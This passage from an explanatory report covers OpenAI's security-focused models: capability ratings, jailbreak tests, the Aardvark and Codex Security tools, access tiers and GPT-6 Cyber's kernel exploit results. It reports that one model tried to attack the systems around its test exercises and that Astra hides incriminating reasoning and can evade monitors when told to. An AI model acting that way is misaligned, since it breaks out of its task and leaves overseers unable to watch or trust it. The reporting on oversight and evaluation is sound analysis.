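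| SRE-Bench: working out how programs function without their source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |

Astra also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in a browser component into exploits. OpenAI discounted this result because some of the flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test with flaws disclosed after Astra's training cutoff. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

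The strongest evidence came from tests in which experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools but no advice. Astra took 29 hours to build a working exploit for a copy of a hardened browser that lacked some of the public version's protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the public version. Within 12 hours, Astra also found a flaw in a hardened operating system and used it to gain privileges that an ordinary user should not have. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers.

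These results go well beyond what Sol achieved, but they don't settle what the rating should be. The framework's zero-day condition refers to "many" hardened critical systems, while OpenAI describes full success against one browser and one operating system. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. Given this doubt, OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious rating. The rating brought costly delays, which makes it more credible than a finding that the product was harmless would be, although it also advertised how powerful Astra was.

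### Whether the release followed the rules

The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This is less strict than Axios suggested in December 2025, when it described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) argues that Astra's safeguards meet the framework's standard. In a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the systems around an exercise instead of solving it. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. At launch, the public version of Astra blocked advanced work such as creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra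 with hacking risks in check*.

With a refusal rate of 91.5 percent, the model failed to refuse about one jailbreak request in twelve, so OpenAI depends on its other safeguards to stop those requests. One of these safeguards, monitoring the model's written reasoning, has become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra reveals less incriminating information in its reasoning than Sol does and can sometimes evade monitors when testers tell it to.

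The framework sets no numerical threshold for whether all this is enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The critical commentary on the framework had already criticized it for leaving it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The release was therefore allowed if OpenAI's judgment was right, but outsiders cannot check that judgment against a fixed standard.

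OpenAI's conduct during development is harder to reconcile with its rules. The framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra but continued some training and testing under stricter controls. It described those controls in August, but did not say when it had chosen a standard for Critical models or how the controls compared with that standard. A strict reader could call this a breach. OpenAI could reply that on August 7 it had not found Astra to be Critical, only that it could not rule this out, and that it paused any work that did not meet its new requirements.

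OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. But it announced a rewrite only on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, while still working out its rules for Critical models, it rated Astra Critical under the old definitions.

Even so, OpenAI did slow down. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading AI company had publicly done so because of a model's hacking abilities. Anthropic, by contrast, said that month that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its own risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

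### Weaknesses in cryptography

In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published December 5, 2026, the two companies said that while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in cryptography now used on the internet. They had informed the American government first, and they did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) that Britain's NCSC, which the American government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

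Replacing cryptography is harder than patching a single program. The same algorithm may protect websites, software updates and bank cards, and two computers can use a new one only if both support it. Organizations have to find every place where they rely on the old algorithms, including devices whose makers no longer provide updates, and coordinate the change with suppliers and customers. The joint statement does not name the weak algorithms, so organizations cannot replace those first. One alternative is to start by protecting data that must stay secret for many years, since an attacker may record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later.

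OpenAI and Anthropic also said in the statement that they had moved up their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. If the methods stay secret, other defenders will have more time to switch. But the two companies made their discoveries separately, so a third group could also find such weaknesses before most organizations have switched.

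## Have OpenAI's tools given defenders an advantage?

OpenAI's tools have helped defenders fix thousands of serious flaws, some within days of a programmer introducing them. It is less clear whether this gives defenders an advantage, because the same models find flaws faster than people can repair them. Nearly all the figures also come from OpenAI, which usually reports its successes without saying how many attempts they took.

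### How Aardvark works

Aardvark is an AI agent that looks for vulnerabilities in code and proposes fixes. OpenAI announced it in October 2025 and built it on GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes four steps:

1. Aardvark reads all of a project's code and writes a threat model, which sets out what the software has to protect and how its design is meant to do that.
2. It checks each commit (a saved change to the code) against the threat model and the rest of the code. When a team first connects a project, it also searches the project's history.
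3. When it suspects a flaw, it tries to trigger it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an attack does no harm.
4. OpenAI's programming agent Codex writes a patch. Aardvark scans the patch and attaches it to its report, and a person decides whether to use it.

Suppose a programmer at an online shop adds a page where customers can download their invoices by number. Under the threat model, customers may see only their own invoices, but the new page doesn't check whether an invoice belongs to the customer requesting it. Aardvark could confirm the flaw by logging in to a copy of the site as one customer and downloading another's invoice.

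Many older tools would miss this flaw. Fuzzing, for example, feeds a program huge amounts of odd input and checks for crashes, but the invoice page doesn't crash. Aardvark instead reads code and runs tests much as a human researcher would.

In OpenAI's tests, Aardvark found 92 percent of the known and deliberately planted vulnerabilities in a set of test projects. It also found many flaws in real open-source software, ten of which received CVE numbers. That was a modest start compared with the more than 40,000 CVEs added in 2024.

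OpenAI did not publish the number of flaws in the test or the rate of false alarms. Without the false-alarm rate, readers can't tell much from the 92 percent figure about how useful Aardvark is, because a tool that flagged every change would find 100 percent of the flaws.

### Why false alarms matter

OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 percent of commits introduce a bug. Suppose every bug is a security flaw, so that 120 of 10,000 commits are bad. At a detection rate of 92 percent, Aardvark would catch about 110 of them and miss 10. If it also wrongly flagged 5 percent of the 9,880 clean commits (an invented figure), it would raise 494 false alarms, and only 18 percent of its 604 warnings would be real. At an hour each, the false alarms would take one engineer about 12 working weeks to check.

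The sandbox test is meant to prevent this. If it removed 95 percent of the false alarms and kept every real flaw, the engineer would get about 135 reports, four in five of them real. In practice the test will probably discard some real flaws, because some appear only on particular hardware or after a rare sequence of events. Many bugs also have nothing to do with security, so real flaws would be rarer than in this example and false alarms would matter more.

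### From Aardvark to Codex Security

In March 2026, OpenAI renamed its Aardvark tool Codex Security and built it into Codex. In 30 days of testing with early customers, the tool scanned more than 1.2 million commits and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders*. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said the tool had "contributed to" fixing more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities, but did not explain what counted as a contribution or say how many of these flaws the software's owners would have found anyway.

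By June, Codex Security had scanned over 30 million commits in more than 30,000 codebases, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). People had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had automatically judged over 500,000 to be fixed. The lower figure is more reliable, since flagged code can also disappear when someone rewrites it for another reason. It exceeds the number of CVEs reported in 2024, although most flaws in a company's private code never get a CVE number. OpenAI didn't break its totals down by severity or say how many findings remained open, so they don't show whether customers were keeping up with the findings.

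### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

By June 2026, OpenAI saw patching as the bottleneck and wrote that defenders were "overwhelmed with the number of vulnerabilities found". A vulnerability report protects people only after someone confirms the flaw, writes and tests a patch, coordinates its release and gets users to install it.

AI can write patches, but The Hacker News (2026) cited research in which advanced models, including GPT-5.5, sometimes failed to fix a flaw completely or added a new one. Maintainers therefore have to review each patch carefully, and open-source projects have few people to do it. OpenAI cites a Linux Foundation and Harvard study of widely used projects, which found that in 94 percent of them, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90 percent of the code added in a year.

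Maintainers now have to sort through thousands of reports, many of them false alarms. In response, OpenAI founded Patch the Planet with the security company Trail of Bits. Its engineers use OpenAI's models to look for flaws, but they check every finding by hand before a maintainer sees it. They reproduce the evidence, remove duplicates, correct the severity and write the patch the way the maintainer prefers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says this review is needed because its models still produce "a high volume of false positives".

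The first round covered 19 projects and found hundreds of issues. It led to dozens of merged patches, with many other cases still in progress. The models saved time. For instance, engineers built a fuzzing system in less than a day that Trail of Bits thought would normally take at least several weeks. But Trail of Bits committed its entire security research team to the effort. Codex Security was already scanning more than 30,000 codebases, and there aren't enough experts to give them all the same treatment.

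The best evidence that defenders are getting ahead comes from web browsers. OpenAI's researchers found five exploitable flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome that runs JavaScript. Three were found and fixed within days of entering the code. GPT-5.5 also found a flaw in Firefox during a safety test. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest where researchers demonstrate new exploits. OpenAI says the patch led five of the six teams entered with a Firefox exploit to withdraw. If so, one patch blocked several independently developed exploits, which suggests that different people often find the same flaw.

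Results are more mixed for the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most servers and many small devices. TechSpot reported that AI tools caught most of the bugs in recent versions, and that the number of CVEs (publicly catalogued vulnerabilities) could pass 2,000 with version 7.3. Most of these are minor or affect obsolete code. Maintainers have responded partly by deleting old drivers instead of patching them.

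Even an unannounced Linux fix can alert attackers. Techzine reported that in 2026 the discoverer of a flaw called Dirty Frag had to publish it early because a third party had worked it out from a fix that developers had released without explanation. It isn't clear whether AI played a part, but models that can work out a flaw from its fix make it harder to repair open-source software quietly.

Cases like these don't show how patching is going overall. That would take figures on how long serious flaws go unfixed and how soon users install the fixes, and OpenAI's totals include neither.

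### Who gets the less restricted models

A model that refuses every request to write an exploit also refuses defenders who want to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 to address this. Users who verify their identity get fewer refusals, and by April the company was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the models' answers differ by level of access. A user asks for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers to write a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refuses when the user asks it to attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller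 group of approved users, prepares that attack and tries it on the test server. The model can't verify that the user has permission to attack the site, so OpenAI has to rely on its vetting of users.

In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers under Daybreak, its wider program for defenders. Daybreak Blue is for most security teams and gives them general models without the outer filters that block suspicious requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model carried out requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login:

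| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference for these requests because Sol itself still refuses them. Blue helps more with everyday defense, such as analyzing malware or investigating a break-in. The Red model allowed much more. In one example, it accepted a request for a tool that bypasses the password store on Apple computers and decrypts Chrome's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. Security testers may need such a tool, but thieves could also use it.

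OpenAI checks users' identities, monitors their activity and requires them to attest to how they will use the models. Since September it has also required individual members to use hardware security keys, because a criminal who stole a defender's account could use the defender's model. OpenAI acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risks from users and from the models' own behavior. It advises customers to run these models in isolation and to have risky actions reviewed before the model takes them.

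Vetted defenders still have to pay for the models. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page now offers $1 billion in credits, a hundred times what it committed to its Grant Program in February.

### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest security model, on November 5, 2026. It is a version of Astra trained for security work, and OpenAI rates it Critical as well. It reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and developed working exploits for 948 of them, or 55 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same supporting software.

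OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes how a team of agents did this work. Some searched the kernel for suspicious code and others analyzed the results. The system then confirmed the flaws, tested whether they were exploitable and generated patches. Each of the 948 exploits gives an ordinary user full control of the computer, but an attacker would first need some other way in, such as a stolen password.

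*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 for each exploitable flaw. Both attackers and defenders could benefit from that price. An attacker with the same model could stop at the first exploit that works. Linux's maintainers need to fix all 948 flaws, but each fix protects every machine that installs it, and $1.2 million is little money for software used so widely. The exploits also help maintainers decide what to fix first, since they distinguish the 948 flaws shown to be exploitable from the other 776.

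Until the fixes reach users, however, attackers can use the same list of flaws to break into Linux machines. In *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported that a third of the flaws were already under public discussion, so attackers may have known about some of them. OpenAI's system generated patches, but maintainers must still accept them and owners must still install them, so "patched" in the headline is an overstatement. OpenAI says the maintainers are moving quickly.

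Firefox is an easier case because one organization maintains it and can send updates directly to its users. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla classified as high severity, and showed that 30 known ones were worse than previously thought. OpenAI also suggested fixes, and Mozilla had begun distributing updates by November 7, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). This is stronger evidence of a benefit than the Linux result because Mozilla judged the severity itself and the fixes were reaching users.

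### Wide or narrow access

OpenAI defended wide access in April 2026, writing that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It prefers objective criteria, such as identity checks, to a list of favored partners. Small organizations and independent researchers would rarely be on such a list, though attackers target small organizations too. Caution also hinders defenders who already have access to AI. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them met high refusal rates from all the leading companies' models.

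Anthropic took the narrower approach and gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The model's test results help explain the caution. Anthropic had its models try to write working exploits for Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. When abilities change this fast, a company may not learn what a model can do until after others are using it.

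Narrow access also limits the number of accounts that can be misused or stolen. Identity checks confirm who users are, but can't predict whether they will misuse the model or have their passwords stolen. Suppose one approved user in 1,000 misuses the model or loses control of an account. OpenAI would then have about a 5 percent chance of at least one such case among 50 partners, but should expect five among 5,000 users. Monitoring may catch them, but perhaps only after the model has written an exploit.

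Limiting a model to a few partners protects people only until attackers get a similar model elsewhere, so the main benefit is that software makers have time to fix their products first.

The two companies differ less in practice than in their arguments, and their remaining disagreement is largely about how soon to give more people access. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber first to a select group within Daybreak Red and plans to extend it to the tier's other customers. It also lets security companies use its models on their customers' behalf, so the customers benefit without getting direct access. In August, OpenAI extended this arrangement to its specialized models (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026).

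The case for wide access is stronger for models that help with everyday defense than for models that write exploits. A hospital that uses Firefox gains little from being able to attack it. The hospital needs Mozilla's update and someone to install it. It may also want help searching its logs for intruders, which the general models in Daybreak Blue can provide. Independent researchers and professional testers lose more when a company restricts its exploit-writing models, because they need to show that a flaw is real before a software maker will act on it.
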